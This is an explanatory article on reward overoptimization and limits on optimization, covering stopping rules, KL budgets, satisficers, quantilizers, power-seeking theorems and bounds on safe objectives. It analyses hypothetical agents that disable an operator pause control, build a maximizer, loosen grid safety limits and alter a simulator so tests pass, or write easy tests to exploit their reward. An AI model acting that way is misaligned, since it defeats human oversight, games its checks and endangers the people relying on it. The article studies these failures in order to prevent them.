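In the support example, the reward vector has length 2.24, so the threshold is 2.24 × sin 45° = 1.58. The proxy gains 2.24 per unit of movement before the turn and 1 after it, which is below the threshold, so training stops at the turn. If the designer knew the angle was at most 20°, the threshold would be 0.76 and training would continue to the end.

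Until the rule stops training, no step can lower true reward, whichever admissible objective is the true one. The next step would lower it for at least one of them. Karwowski and colleagues call the stopping point worst-case optimal, meaning that no other policy on the path has a higher guaranteed true reward. If reward is measured as gain over the starting policy, this holds when the path turns only once. In the example, the guaranteed gain is 1.25 at the turn and 1.00 at the end. When the path turns several times, however, a step that lowers the gain under one admissible objective may still raise the lowest gain across all of them, so a later policy may have a higher guarantee. A safer description is that the rule finds the last point before true reward could fall.

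Laidlaw and colleagues proved a guarantee of the same form for the chi-squared penalty. If the correlation r between the proxy and true reward equals cos θ, their factor √(1 − r²) is sin θ. Both results compare the gain in proxy score with the distance moved, but Laidlaw and colleagues measure from the reference policy, while the stopping rule checks each step.

Karwowski and colleagues also derive a training objective for finding the policy with the best worst case among all policies, not only those on one path. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) develops a similar method that trains a policy against a set of plausible rewards sufficiently correlated with the true one.

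All of this depends on θ. If the designer overestimates it, training stops sooner than necessary, but with an underestimate the policy can, in the worst case, lose as much true reward as it would with no stopping rule. When experts can score some behavior directly, the designer can estimate θ from their scores.

A commenter on the team's online summary of *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* objected that a limit on the angle assumes the proxy is roughly right everywhere. In cases like the cobra bounty, the proxy fails completely once behavior changes. The theorem still holds there if θ is large enough to cover the failure, but a designer who estimates θ from behavior before that change will probably get a value that is too small.

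### What the rule costs

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on small simulated tasks, such as crossing a grid without slipping off a cliff. For each task, they drew a true reward and an unrelated reward at random, then blended them in different proportions to make ten proxies. They optimized each proxy at a range of pressures. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. The fall tended to be larger and come earlier when the proxy was further from the true reward.

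The rule prevented every fall. The table shows how much true reward the rule lost compared with optimizing the proxy fully, for one of two training methods. The other method gave similar averages.

| Task | Average loss | Median loss | Largest gain from stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 44% | 44% | 14% |
| Grid with a safe path | 41% | 36% | 62% |
| Plain grid | 29% | 21% | 21% |
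| Branching tree | 20% | 10% | 49% |
| Random connections between situations | 10% | 0.1% | 43% |

These figures are the clearest measurement of how much reward is lost by stopping early to get a guarantee, and they may be too low. The true peak is never below the end of the path, so the loss from under-optimization, which is measured from the peak, is at least as large as the loss in the table. The losses also vary widely around the averages. With random connections, stopping early lost almost no reward in half of the cases but nearly all of it in the worst case.

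Stopping this early gives up a lot of reward because the rule protects against every admissible true reward. Just past the stopping point, almost all of those rewards would still rise, but the rule ends training if even one would fall. In the support example, stopping at the turn avoids a loss of 0.25 points if refunds are bad but gives up a gain of 0.75 if they are good. If both are equally likely, continuing gains 0.25 points on average. More generally, if the possible true rewards are spread evenly around the proxy, their average points in the same direction as the proxy. Further optimization then always raises the *expected* true reward, so the only benefit of stopping early is protection in case the actual true reward would fall.

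Even when there was a fall to prevent, stopping early often lost more than it saved. Karwowski and colleagues fitted a line to these cases, relating the loss from stopping to the size of the fall. By that line, stopping breaks even when the fall is about 21% of the range between the worst and best policies. Individual cases varied widely around the line, but most falls in the full experiment were small.

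Early stopping gives up less as θ gets smaller. At 60°, training must stop once the proxy's gain per unit of movement drops below 87% of its maximum possible rate. At 30° the threshold is 50%, and at 10° it is 17%, so training can continue past many more turns. The researchers had the advantage of being able to calculate θ in their experiments, because they had built both rewards. The 19.3% figure also depends on how they sampled the rewards, so it isn't an estimate of how often real proxies fail.

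A designer can also treat the rule as a signal to gather more information. Karwowski and colleagues describe a procedure that obtains a more accurate proxy, with a smaller θ, whenever the rule would stop training, and then continues. They prove that it eventually reaches the best policy for the true objective if the proxies keep improving toward it. In the support example, the designer would only need to find out at the turn whether more refunds are a good idea. That takes far less work than checking everything in advance, and it avoids giving up all further improvement.

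### Early peaks in preference training

The evidence on when to stop training large language models comes from measured curves. No one can compute these models' occupancy measures exactly, and another commenter on the online summary doubted that their training resembles steepest ascent through a polytope.

Direct preference optimization and its relatives train on a fixed set of human comparisons, and training should often stop well before one full pass through the data, called an *epoch*. When Rafailov and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models with a weak KL constraint, most performed best within the first quarter of an epoch and then got worse.

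Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, found the same pattern in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained to summarize Reddit posts, using a gold reward model as the true objective. With a weak constraint, several methods peaked after 30–40% of the data. A method that adds a chi-squared penalty was one exception.

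Nguyen and colleagues think this happens because these methods learn only from old answers. As the policy moves away from the reference policy, the training loss can make both answers in a pair less likely, and other answers, which nobody has compared, then become more likely.

One remedy gives each pair of answers a weight based on how likely the current policy is to write them, relative to the reference policy. As the policy moves away from the reference, most weights shrink and training gradually stops. With a weak constraint, this happened at about 30 nats, without anyone evaluating the model along the way. In a separate dialogue experiment, GPT-4 preferred the resulting model's answers to the reference answers 74.0% of the time, compared with 71.1% for ordinary direct preference optimization. But the stopping point depends on how much the policy still resembles the old data, not on the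 quality of its answers, so it may not be near the true peak on another task.

### Stopping on the proxy or on the true score

*Critical-State RL* (Chen, Zhao et al., 2026) compares the two choices in an example built from simple formulas rather than measurements of a real model. If z is the amount of optimization, the proxy score is $1-e^{-z}$ and the true reward is $1-e^{-z}-0.15z$. The proxy score always rises, while the true reward peaks at 0.565 around step 10.

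They added random noise to each evaluation and stopped training when the score had not improved for four evaluations in a row, a delay called *patience*. Over 400 simulated runs, the averages were:

| Stopping rule | Average stopping step | True reward | Shortfall from the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch the true reward | 9.2 | 0.560 | 1% |
| Watch the proxy score | 19.0 | 0.547 | 3% |
| Train to step 60 | 60 | 0.449 | 21% |

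Using the proxy score to decide when to stop training seems to work almost as well as using the true reward, but this is partly luck. The proxy score never stops rising, and training stops only because evaluation noise eventually hides the slow gains, so with perfectly accurate evaluations training would never stop.

The proxy's curve also doesn't show how large the hidden penalty is. When Chen and colleagues raised the penalty from 0.15 to 0.45 per unit of z, the peak in true reward moved to step 2. The proxy's curve stayed the same, so a designer watching it would still stop around step 19. By then, according to the formulas, true reward would be about −0.17, worse than before training.

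### What can trigger a stop in practice

The signals that training already produces are the easiest to collect, but they are poor guides to when to stop. Rafailov and colleagues found that, among models of the same size, neither the training loss nor how accurately a model ranks pairs of answers had much relation to output quality. A designer could also imitate Karwowski and colleagues' rule by tracking how much the proxy score gains per unit of √KL, but this would have given little warning in Gao and colleagues' experiments, where the proxy score kept rising roughly in proportion to √KL at high divergence.

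A KL budget is more useful if the team bases it on an earlier run in which they measured where true performance peaked. The budget takes almost no effort to apply, and a KL penalty often has much the same effect. The team has to measure the peak again after changing the reward model or the training method.

Otherwise, someone has to score saved copies of the model independently. A few copies are enough, because the true curve is often flat near its peak. Under the law that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning, a team that saves a copy every fifth of the way to the peak will always have one within a tenth of that distance from the peak. Using that copy loses at most about 0.5% of the gain.

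Passing the peak is harder to detect. Suppose the win rate rises from 50% before training to 70% at the peak. By the same law, going 40% farther than the peak lowers it by only 1.4 points, and each copy needs about 8,400 comparisons for that difference to reach two standard errors. Going twice as far as the peak lowers it by 7.7 points, which takes about 300 comparisons per copy to detect by the same standard. So a team with a few hundred ratings per copy will often notice the decline only when training is far past the peak. If the team has kept earlier copies, it can return to one of them and lose only computing time.

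The independent test should resemble the work people want done. Chen and colleagues describe a training run in which a 120-billion-parameter model learned what to do when a software tool it needed was missing at first. Its score on tasks like those in training rose from 0.602 to 0.718 at step 35, but its best score on the benchmark the team was trying to improve came at step 15. The team tested each saved version of the model on the benchmark only once, and repeated tests of such models can differ by 3 to 5 points, so the exact step is uncertain.

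An average score can also hide declines on particular kinds of task. In another run, a smaller model's overall benchmark score stayed between 59.2% and 60.2% from step 25 to step 45. But from step 30 to step 45, its accuracy fell from 72% to 68% on ordinary multi-step tasks, which the training didn't target, and from 61% to 53% on tasks with long contexts. A team that looked only at the overall score would have had no reason to prefer the earlier copy.

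A sudden improvement in one score but not in a related one is another good reason to pause and read the outputs. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites a case where a prompt change raised the score for a model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model had only started using the expected vocabulary and was no more precise at identifying defects.

### The risk of stopping too soon

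Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), who train image generators, warn in *GRPO-Guard* that early stopping may leave the policy under-optimized. One reason is that evaluations are noisy, so a few unlucky scores in a row can look like the end of progress, especially when the team tests often on a small number of prompts.

A real plateau can mislead a team too. Suppose a bad answer's proxy score is above the policy's current average but below the best answer's score. Training may first make the bad answer more common, and the policy can stay near it for a long time before moving to the best one. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that errors of this kind can slow the rise in true reward, even when they are too small to change which answer has the highest proxy score. A team that stops on the plateau keeps a policy that often gives the bad answer.

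True performance can even fall before it rises, as in the earlier example of padded and thorough answers. Waiting longer before stopping helps in all these cases. A team with enough computing time can train well past the first apparent peak, choose a saved copy afterward, and check it on fresh prompts.

Training past the peak and then going back is safe only if the extra training does no harm. When a model writes practice summaries, only the graders see the bad ones. But a support agent that learns from live calls would pay unjustified refunds while its designers waited for enough data to show a decline. Karwowski and colleagues recommend their rule for situations in which preventing a decline matters much more than getting good performance, and the live support agent could be such a case.

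## Does restraint still help when the agent is very capable?

Restraint can still protect people from a very capable agent if it keeps the agent close to behavior people trust. Giving the agent a modest target protects them much less, because a capable agent can reach it by drastic means. In theory, some amount of restraint makes even a very poor objective useful, but nobody knows how to find that amount in advance. Restraint may also make a capable agent much less useful.

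Capability matters because the forms of Goodhart's law tend to appear at different strengths of optimization. Demski and Garrabrant expect the regressional form first, then the causal and extremal forms, and the adversarial form last. A system's own optimization must be powerful enough before it can produce something that works against the designers, so tests on a weaker agent can miss this failure.

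### An agent that doesn't try too hard

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) surveys eight research areas for making increasingly intelligent systems serve their operators' interests. It concentrates on two obstacles, specifying the right objective and avoiding harm when the objective doesn't quite match what the designer intended. Mild optimization, in which an agent pursues its goal only to a limited degree, addresses the second.

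A goal with an upper limit isn't enough to make an agent mild. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 if a water tank is full and 0 otherwise. Once the tank looks full, a maximizer can still increase its expected reward, because the gauge might be wrong. It can raise its confidence that the tank is full from 99.9% to 99.99% by adding sensors, and raise it further by guarding the tank against anyone who might drain it. A mild optimizer would fill the tank, check the gauge and stop. The research problem is to define "stop" in a way that still holds when the agent can think of far more options than its designers can.

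### Why a threshold protects so little

A satisficer accepts any plan whose score reaches a threshold. Suppose an agent runs a warehouse, and its proxy is the share of orders shipped on time. The operators sometimes pause it for inspections, which makes some orders late. The agent has found three plans:

| Plan | Orders shipped on time |
|---|---|
| A: run the warehouse and accept the pauses | 93% |
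| B: disable the pause control | 97% |
| C: build a second system that maximizes on-time orders and put it in charge | 99.9% |

With a threshold of 98%, only plan C is acceptable, so the satisficer builds a maximizer. With a threshold of 95%, plan B is acceptable too, but plan A still isn't. The operators' own inspections make 95% impossible to reach honestly, so even an agent with this lower threshold comes into conflict with the operators.

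Lowering the threshold to 90% makes the safe plan, plan A, acceptable because the agent no longer needs to defeat the pauses, but it doesn't make plans B and C less attractive. All three plans are acceptable, so which one the agent picks depends on how it searches. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes satisficers that take the first action above the threshold. If such an agent happens to consider plan C first, it stops there. A satisficer that picks at random from all acceptable plans chooses plan A one time in three.

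A high threshold can make a satisficer behave exactly like a maximizer. *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018) points out that if the threshold lies between the values of the best and second-best actions, the satisficer must take the best one. For example, if those actions succeed 70% and 60% of the time, a threshold of 65% rules out the second. Designers who demand nearly the best possible score will therefore get much the same behavior from a satisficer as from a maximizer, including any exploit that scores highest on the proxy.

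### Aiming for a range

Adding an upper limit seems to solve this. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes agents that try to bring the expected totals of one or more measured quantities into a target region, called an *aspiration*. In the paper's shopping example, an agent should buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. The agent has no reason to make any of these quantities as large or as small as possible.

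With a single quantity, the method works roughly as follows:

1. Working backward from the end of the task, calculate the lowest and highest expected totals the agent can still reach from each situation.
2. Pick a candidate action by any rule at all.
3. If the agent can still meet the target after that action, take it. Otherwise, choose at random between it and a counteracting action, with probabilities that bring the average into the target range.
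4. Update the target for the new situation and repeat.

Dima and colleagues prove that the expected total falls within the target range whenever the original target is feasible. Their targets can shrink along the way, so even an agent that starts with a target of "at least 90%" avoids maximizing in more situations than an ordinary satisficer.

In the warehouse, a target of 90% to 94% doesn't rule out plans B and C, because the guarantee covers only the average. Suppose the agent's freely chosen candidate is plan C, and the counteracting action is to ship nothing. The method gives the candidate the highest probability it can, so the agent carries out plan C about 94% of the time and ships nothing the other 6%. On average, 94% of orders go out on time, so the upper limit lowers the agent's score but doesn't stop it from building a maximizer.

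The protection therefore has to come from the rule that picks the candidate. Many policies can meet the same target, and Dima and colleagues suggest using that freedom for safety. The agent could prefer actions that make the total less variable, or that stay close to a default policy learned from people. It could also avoid situations with a high *disordering potential*, which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it tried. If every choice leads to a different, certain future, this is the natural logarithm of the number of futures the agent could still bring about, which is 0.69 for two futures and 6.9 for a thousand. Such a rule would probably count against plan C, since a system that maximizes on-time orders could do many different things. Dima and colleagues advise against fully optimizing these safety measures too, and suggest picking actions at random, with safer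 ones more likely.

Users can also limit the probability of events they don't want, such as allowing at most a 0.1% chance that the pause control is disabled. If the on-time target is 95%, there may be no policy that satisfies both conditions, and the calculation shows this before the agent does anything. A satisficer with the same target would have disabled the control. But the limit works only for events that someone thought to list.

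The guarantee also assumes a finite model of the environment with known probabilities. Preliminary experiments by Dima and colleagues suggest that an agent with a target for a single quantity could instead use reinforcement learning to learn what it needs. A more capable agent would have a more accurate model, so its averages would be more reliable. But the target would still leave out harms that nobody measures.

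### Power-seeking without maximizing

A different objection applies to satisficers and some quantilizers. Turner and Tadepalli argue in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) that an agent can tend to seek power without maximizing anything. They use "seeking power" to mean moving to situations from which an agent could achieve a wide range of goals, and the simplest case is staying alive.

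The main example comes from Pac-Man. If the player goes left, a ghost kills it. If it goes right, it can get either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. A maximizer survives in four of the six cases, because two of the three outcomes require survival. A satisficer with a threshold of 3 chooses at random between the outcomes worth 10 and 5. It always survives in the two cases where death is worth 0, and survives half the time in the other four. On average it survives two-thirds of the time, the same as the maximizer.

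Turner and Tadepalli call a decision rule *retargetable* if changing its settings, such as which outcome gets which value, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. They prove that if the outcomes that require power contain n copies of the outcomes that don't, then at least n times as many settings direct the rule toward power as away from it. The proof covers maximizers, minimizers, best-of-k selection, satisficers, and quantilizers with a uniform base distribution.

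The result is less damaging to quantilizers than it sounds. An agent that picked one of the three Pac-Man outcomes at random would also survive two-thirds of the time, so the tendency comes from the number of outcomes of each kind. A uniform base distribution over *outcomes* is very different from a trusted distribution over *actions*. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate a similar difference by contrasting turning a steering wheel at random with driving to a random destination. If 500 outcomes require power and one doesn't, a uniform choice among them leads to power 99.8% of the time. But if people's own plans for the task involve seizing power once in 10,000 cases, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 that starts from those plans seizes power at most 1% of the time.

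The objection stands for satisficers that choose among outcomes, but it applies to most settings, not to every agent. Designers don't choose objectives by shuffling values at random, and theirs could be among the minority that lead away from power. Turner and Tadepalli list an AI aligned with human interests as a case where their results aren't worrying.

Turner and Tadepalli's examples also suggest that a tendency to seek power can stay hidden until an agent is capable enough. In the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, many more final screens are possible if the player leaves the first room. An early deep reinforcement learning system called DQN never learned to leave, whatever reward it was offered, so changing its reward couldn't redirect it to the other rooms. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores much better, can probably be redirected to many different results. Turner and Tadepalli speculate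 that better training methods will generally be easier to redirect, since people want methods that can teach an agent almost any task. If so, designers who see no power-seeking in a weak agent have little evidence about whether a stronger one will seek power.

### How much does a safe objective have to contain?

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues ask how much a designer must tell a very capable agent to avoid a catastrophe. Their agent knows exactly how its environment works and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The designer fixes the proxy in advance, and it depends only on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about. True rewards range from −1 to 1.

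Their definition of catastrophe uses two reference values:

- The *contemporary value*, V₀, is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen with no information about the environment or about what people want. The untrained humanoid robot that falls over and lies there, useless but harmless, follows such a policy.
- The *primordial value*, V̄, is the best expected true reward from maximizing a reward function that contains no information about what people want. Here the agent uses its full knowledge of the environment to pursue an essentially arbitrary goal, and may rearrange the world to do so.

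Marklund and colleagues consider cases where V₀ is well above zero and V̄ is close to zero. They choose a safety threshold V†, below which performance is catastrophic, between V̄ + σ̄/2 and V₀. Here σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward under the arbitrary goal.

Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. If the agent does nothing, the grid runs as well as it did before. If it acts randomly, it probably can't write a change that the utility would accept. But suppose it is extremely capable, and its proxy objective rewards fewer power outages and more passed simulation tests. Most outages happen because sensor readings cross a safety limit and trigger a protective shutdown, so the agent loosens the limits. It then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. Its score improves while the risk of a catastrophic blackout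 grows. The utility could fix this flaw in the proxy once it knew about it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible flaws to list in advance.

Their main theorem gives a lower bound on the information a safe proxy must contain. If the agent's expected true reward is at least V†, then

$$I(r^*;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(V^\dagger\,\big\|\,\bar V+\tfrac{\bar\sigma}{2}\right).$$

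The left side is the mutual information between the true reward r\* and the proxy r̂, which is the number of bits of information the proxy contains about what people want. On the right, p<sub>att</sub> is the *attainability* of the most attainable outcome. An outcome's attainability is the average probability, across possible environments, that a fully informed agent could bring it about. The last factor is the KL divergence between two biased coins, one landing heads with probability V† and the other with probability V̄ + σ̄/2.

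In the simplest version of the model, every outcome is either safe, with reward 1, or unsafe, with reward 0, and σ̄ drops out of the bound. Suppose one outcome in 1,000 is safe, and the agent can reach any given outcome in only one environment out of a million. We can then think of the outcomes as a million groups, where the environment determines which group the agent can reach. The designer doesn't know which group that will be. For the result to be safe half the time, the proxy's top-ranked outcome must be safe in about half of the groups. This takes about 4 bits per group, or 4 million bits in total.

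*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that a person's choice between two answers provides at most one bit. The designer would therefore need at least 4 million comparisons, about 60 times as many as Stiennon and colleagues collected for their summaries. But a reward model that starts from a language model has already learned a great deal from people's writing about what they want, and that information also counts toward the bound.

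Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger numbers for the coding agent. Describing one complete future might take terabytes, and the designer might need millions or billions of such descriptions. But the bound depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long it takes to describe one. If one future in 1,000 is safe, about 10 bits are enough to pick out a safe one. The bound reaches terabytes only if safe futures are almost unimaginably rare. That is plausible if most of the futures counted are random arrangements of the world, but much less so if most resemble ordinary life.

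The theorem's strongest assumption is that rewards are independent across outcomes. Learning that one future is good then reveals nothing about any other, even one that differs only in the color of a wall. The theorem also assumes that what people want is unrelated to what the agent can achieve. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the first limitation and prove a second version for outcomes that form known groups, with rewards that are the same within a group and independent between groups. The bound in this version uses the attainability of whole groups.

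This change could make the bound very small. Suppose one group consists of every future in which the coding agent switches itself off and the grid runs as before. If the agent can nearly always reach that group, the attainability factor is close to 1, and the bound is only about 4 bits with the other numbers given above. A bound that small doesn't rule out a safe objective that is easy to specify, though an agent with that objective might be useless. Marklund and colleagues expect the bound to stay large because they assume that all outcomes in a group are reachable in the same environments, which makes the group no easier to reach than any single outcome in it. That assumption is hard to defend for broad groups such as "the power stays on". The theorem is therefore better evidence that a detailed objective is hard to get right than that every short objective is dangerous.

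### Goldilocks' Law

Marklund and colleagues then ask what restraint can do when the proxy contains very little information. They let the agent choose a probability distribution P over policies to maximize

$$\lambda\,E_P[\hat r]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_0),$$

where P₀ is an even mix of the best uninformed policies and λ is the optimization pressure. This is a KL penalty with λ = 1/β, applied to whole policies. At λ = 0 the agent ignores the proxy and gets the contemporary value V₀.

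They prove that for any information limit above zero, some proxy within that limit and some value of λ let the agent do better than V₀. The only extra condition is that some of the best uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others. They call this *Goldilocks' Law*. Too much pressure leads to catastrophe and none gains nothing, but some amount in between does better than either.

The reason is easy to see at very low pressure. The slope of the true reward at λ = 0 equals the average covariance between proxy and true reward across the policies in P₀, so if the proxy is even slightly better than chance at picking out good policies, the first small increase in pressure helps. The theorem does not show how much it helps, and the gain could be tiny.

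An invented example shows why it is hard to find the right λ. Suppose half of the policies in P₀ have a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 0.4, and nearly all the others have a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0.6. A few exploit a flaw, with a proxy reward of 2 and a true reward of 0. The average true reward depends on λ and on how common the exploits are:

| λ | True reward if exploits are one in a million | True reward if exploits are one in a thousand |
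|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.01 |
| 15 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

Both columns have a good λ. But λ = 5 is nearly ideal in one and worse than an uninformed policy in the other, and the designer may not know which column describes the agent. The theorem doesn't help the designer choose λ. It also doesn't show that every proxy has a good λ, since a proxy that tends to favor the worse policies makes things worse from the start.

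Demski and Garrabrant raise a similar concern about quantilizers. Lowering the fraction q seems to improve performance, but it also raises the risk until the agent fails, perhaps suddenly. In the left-hand column, true reward barely changes between λ = 5 and λ = 10, but almost all of it is gone at λ = 15.

Marklund and colleagues regard KL penalties and early stopping as practical ways to apply such a limit, and interpret both as limiting how much the agent learns about its environment. They also point out that these limits reduce how much good the agent can do. As an alternative, they suggest continuing to update the objective while the agent works, through feedback, questions to the designer and observation of what people want. Their theorems don't cover that case. They also don't directly cover today's typical systems, which developers train for a limited time and then stop changing, and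 which may not be maximizing any objective when people use them.

### A revised definition of catastrophe

In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (November 2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy replaced their earlier definition. They call the earlier one problematic because it depends on what an agent with an unrelated goal would achieve, which isn't obvious in every environment. The new definition doesn't refer to such an agent.

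It starts from the *baseline value*, which is the expected true reward if nobody deploys the agent at all. The other end of the scale is the *orthogonal value*, the expected true reward of a sequence of events that has nothing to do with what people want. To make this precise, they use the sequence whose probabilities the shortest computer program can describe. Performance V is η-catastrophic, for η between 0 and 1, if

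$$V\le V_{\text{baseline}}-\eta\,(V_{\text{baseline}}-V_{\text{orthogonal}}).$$

In the small grid example, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. An agent that lowers the value to 7.0 has removed about a tenth of the value people had, while one that lowers it to 3.9 has removed half. The scale can distinguish minor harm, such as a broken vase, from a disaster, which a simple test for "worse than before" can't do.

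One argument that a full drop to the orthogonal value would be catastrophic uses the computer game *Minecraft*, in which players spend a long time building a city. A very short program can fill the world with random blocks or with nothing but air, but it can't describe a city anyone would want. Either result would wipe out everything the players had built. It would still be better than the worst possible result, which for a designer afraid of spiders might be a city of giant spiders. The definition of orthogonal value aims to capture the damage an indifferent agent might do, rather than a malicious one.

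The revision changes the meaning of the information bound more than its mathematics. Under the bound's assumptions, an outcome chosen without regard to what people want has the same expected reward however it is chosen, so maximizing an unrelated reward is as bad as following an unrelated sequence of events. In a real environment, the two may not be equally bad, so anyone applying the bound there has to show that a badly specified agent would end up near the orthogonal value.

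### Is limited optimization worth its cost?

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind considers satisficers and quantilizers as safeguards for advanced AI. It accepts the intuition behind them, that finding an exploit takes more optimization than finding the intended behavior. But it expects them to reduce performance significantly, because this kind of restraint "uniformly restricts the agent's planning and execution capabilities", and so doesn't expect the protection to be worth the loss.

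This is expected but has not been measured. The same document notes that most methods of limiting optimization remain untested in frontier systems, and advises developers to measure the trade-off between safety and performance in conditions as close as possible to real use.

The evidence for this judgment is strongest for hard tasks, where few trusted plans succeed or most of the value lies in rare, exceptional answers. Restraint gives up a lot of performance on such tasks, and people want very capable agents largely for problems like these. Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule also gave up considerable reward on simple simulated tasks.

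The judgment looks too broad for ordinary answers from a language model. Backing off slightly from the true peak lost almost no performance in Gao and colleagues' experiments, and with learned reward models a KL penalty often improved true performance. Developers can also vary restraint by task, and many already use the penalty for some tasks and not for others. An agent could similarly work freely on a draft and face tight limits when it changes a live system, though nobody seems to have measured how much performance that would save.

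DeepMind's document is more positive about limiting how far ahead training teaches an agent to plan. A coding agent that writes tests and then writes code to pass them can learn to write easy tests if its reward depends on the final result. *MONA* (2025) trains each step without rewarding the agent for what that step makes possible later. An overseer approves steps that look useful in their own right, such as a test that covers an important case, so the agent gains nothing from writing an easy test to exploit later. According to DeepMind's document, this is the only method in the group that researchers had tested in frontier systems, and it can prevent such exploits in language model agents.

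This method also has a drawback. An agent trained only on short-term results may be unable to make long plans unless the overseer recognizes and approves good ones. *MONA* presents the planning horizon as a way to trade off safety and performance, but gives an example in which an agent with a longer horizon gets *less* total reward. Shortening the horizon therefore doesn't provably rule out any class of exploit. An agent might still find one by accident, which *MONA* describes as much less dangerous than training an agent to search for one.

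## How far should one back off?

A designer who is unsure where true performance peaks should usually aim slightly below the middle of the plausible range. Backing off much further makes sense if the peak might come very early and the damage keeps growing beyond it. Learning more about where the peak lies often helps more than hedging. Some newer methods avoid part of the problem by backing off only on answers that the proxy is likely to score wrongly.

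### Aiming at an uncertain peak

As before, let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy. Suppose the true gain is

$$d-\frac{d^2}{2p},$$

which peaks at d = p with a gain of p/2. This is the law Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-n, with α set to 1. If the designer doesn't know p, the average gain is

$$d-\frac{d^2}{2}\,E\!\left[\frac1p\right],$$

and the best choice is d = 1/E[1/p]. This is the harmonic mean of the possible peaks, which is never above their ordinary average.

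Suppose the peak is equally likely to be at 1 or at 2:

| d | Gain if the peak is at 1 | Gain if the peak is at 2 | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.625 |
| 1.33 | 0.444 | 0.889 | 0.667 |
| 1.50 | 0.375 | 0.938 | 0.656 |
| 2.00 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.500 |

The best d is 1.33, below the average peak of 1.5, but aiming at 1.33 instead of 1.5 raises the average gain by less than 2%. The law for reinforcement learning gives a similar answer. If α is known and the peak is equally likely to be at 5 or at 10, the best d is about 6.8, below the average peak of 7.5.

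A small chance of a very early peak matters much more. Suppose the peak is at 2 with 95% probability and at 0.2 with 5% probability. The average peak is 1.91, but the best d is 1.38. Backing off from 2 to 1.38 lowers the gain from 1.00 to 0.90 in the likely case and reduces the loss from 8.0 to 3.4 in the unlikely case. The average gain rises from 0.55 to 0.69.

This retreat helps only because the formula lets the damage grow without limit. Suppose instead that the result can never be more than 1 point worse than the reference policy. If the peak is at 0.2, the policy reaches this worst result at d = 0.86, and going further does no more harm. In that case, retreating from 2 to 1.38 protects nothing and lowers the average gain from 0.90 to 0.81. A designer therefore has to consider how likely an overshoot is, how bad it could get, and whether a retreat would make it less bad. The angle-based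 stopping rule does not take likelihood into account.

In both examples, knowing the peak helps more than hedging. In the first, a designer who knew p would gain 0.75 on average, which is 0.083 more than the best hedge achieves. The best hedge improves on aiming at 1.5 by only 0.010. In the second, knowing p would raise the average gain from 0.69 to 0.955.

### How the budget should grow with the data

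Aouad and colleagues worked out how the KL budget should depend on the number of human comparisons used to train the reward model, a number the team always knows.

In their theoretical model, the true rewards of all possible answers are independent and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a share s of the answers relevant. The team has M comparisons between pairs of answers and a KL budget of K nats. No policy can then gain more than

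$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2sM)\}}.$$

The formula combines two limits. First, moving a policy by K nats can raise the average of a normally distributed reward by at most σ√(2K). Second, the data cover only some of the possible answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2sM are relevant to a given prompt, and the team knows nothing about the rest. Even if the comparisons identified the best of those 2sM answers, its reward would average at most about σ√(2 log(2sM)) above the mean.

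Aouad and colleagues also constructed a dataset and a proxy that, for large budgets and datasets, achieve a true gain of about σ√(2 min{K, log(s√M)}), which is within a factor of √2 of the upper limit. The true gain thus scales as the square root of the smaller of log M and K, and the budget K should grow like log M. Increasing K more slowly forgoes possible improvement, and increasing it faster risks overoptimization.

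The divergence of best-of-n is about log n − 1, where n is the number of draws, so if the budget grows like log M, n grows in proportion to M. Under the formula for the constructed dataset, n grows only in proportion to √M. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justifies between 3 and 10 times as many draws. The formula doesn't give the starting point, because nobody knows s for a real dataset. A team would have to measure its peak once and then use this scaling to adjust the budget as it collects more data.

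As long as K is the smaller of the two quantities, halving it loses 29% of the gain, since √½ is about 0.71. Halving K from the peak of Gao and colleagues' best-of-n law loses only 8.6%. The losses differ because the ceiling has no rounded top. It rises with √K until the data limit takes over, then stays level. A team whose budget is far below what its data can support is on the steep part of the curve, where backing off sacrifices much of the gain.

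The ceiling also never falls as optimization pressure increases. In the proofs, the proxy scores each answer by its expected true reward given the comparisons, so extra pressure can't lower the average true reward. Reward models trained in practice don't have this property, so going over the budget can lower the true reward as well as waste effort.

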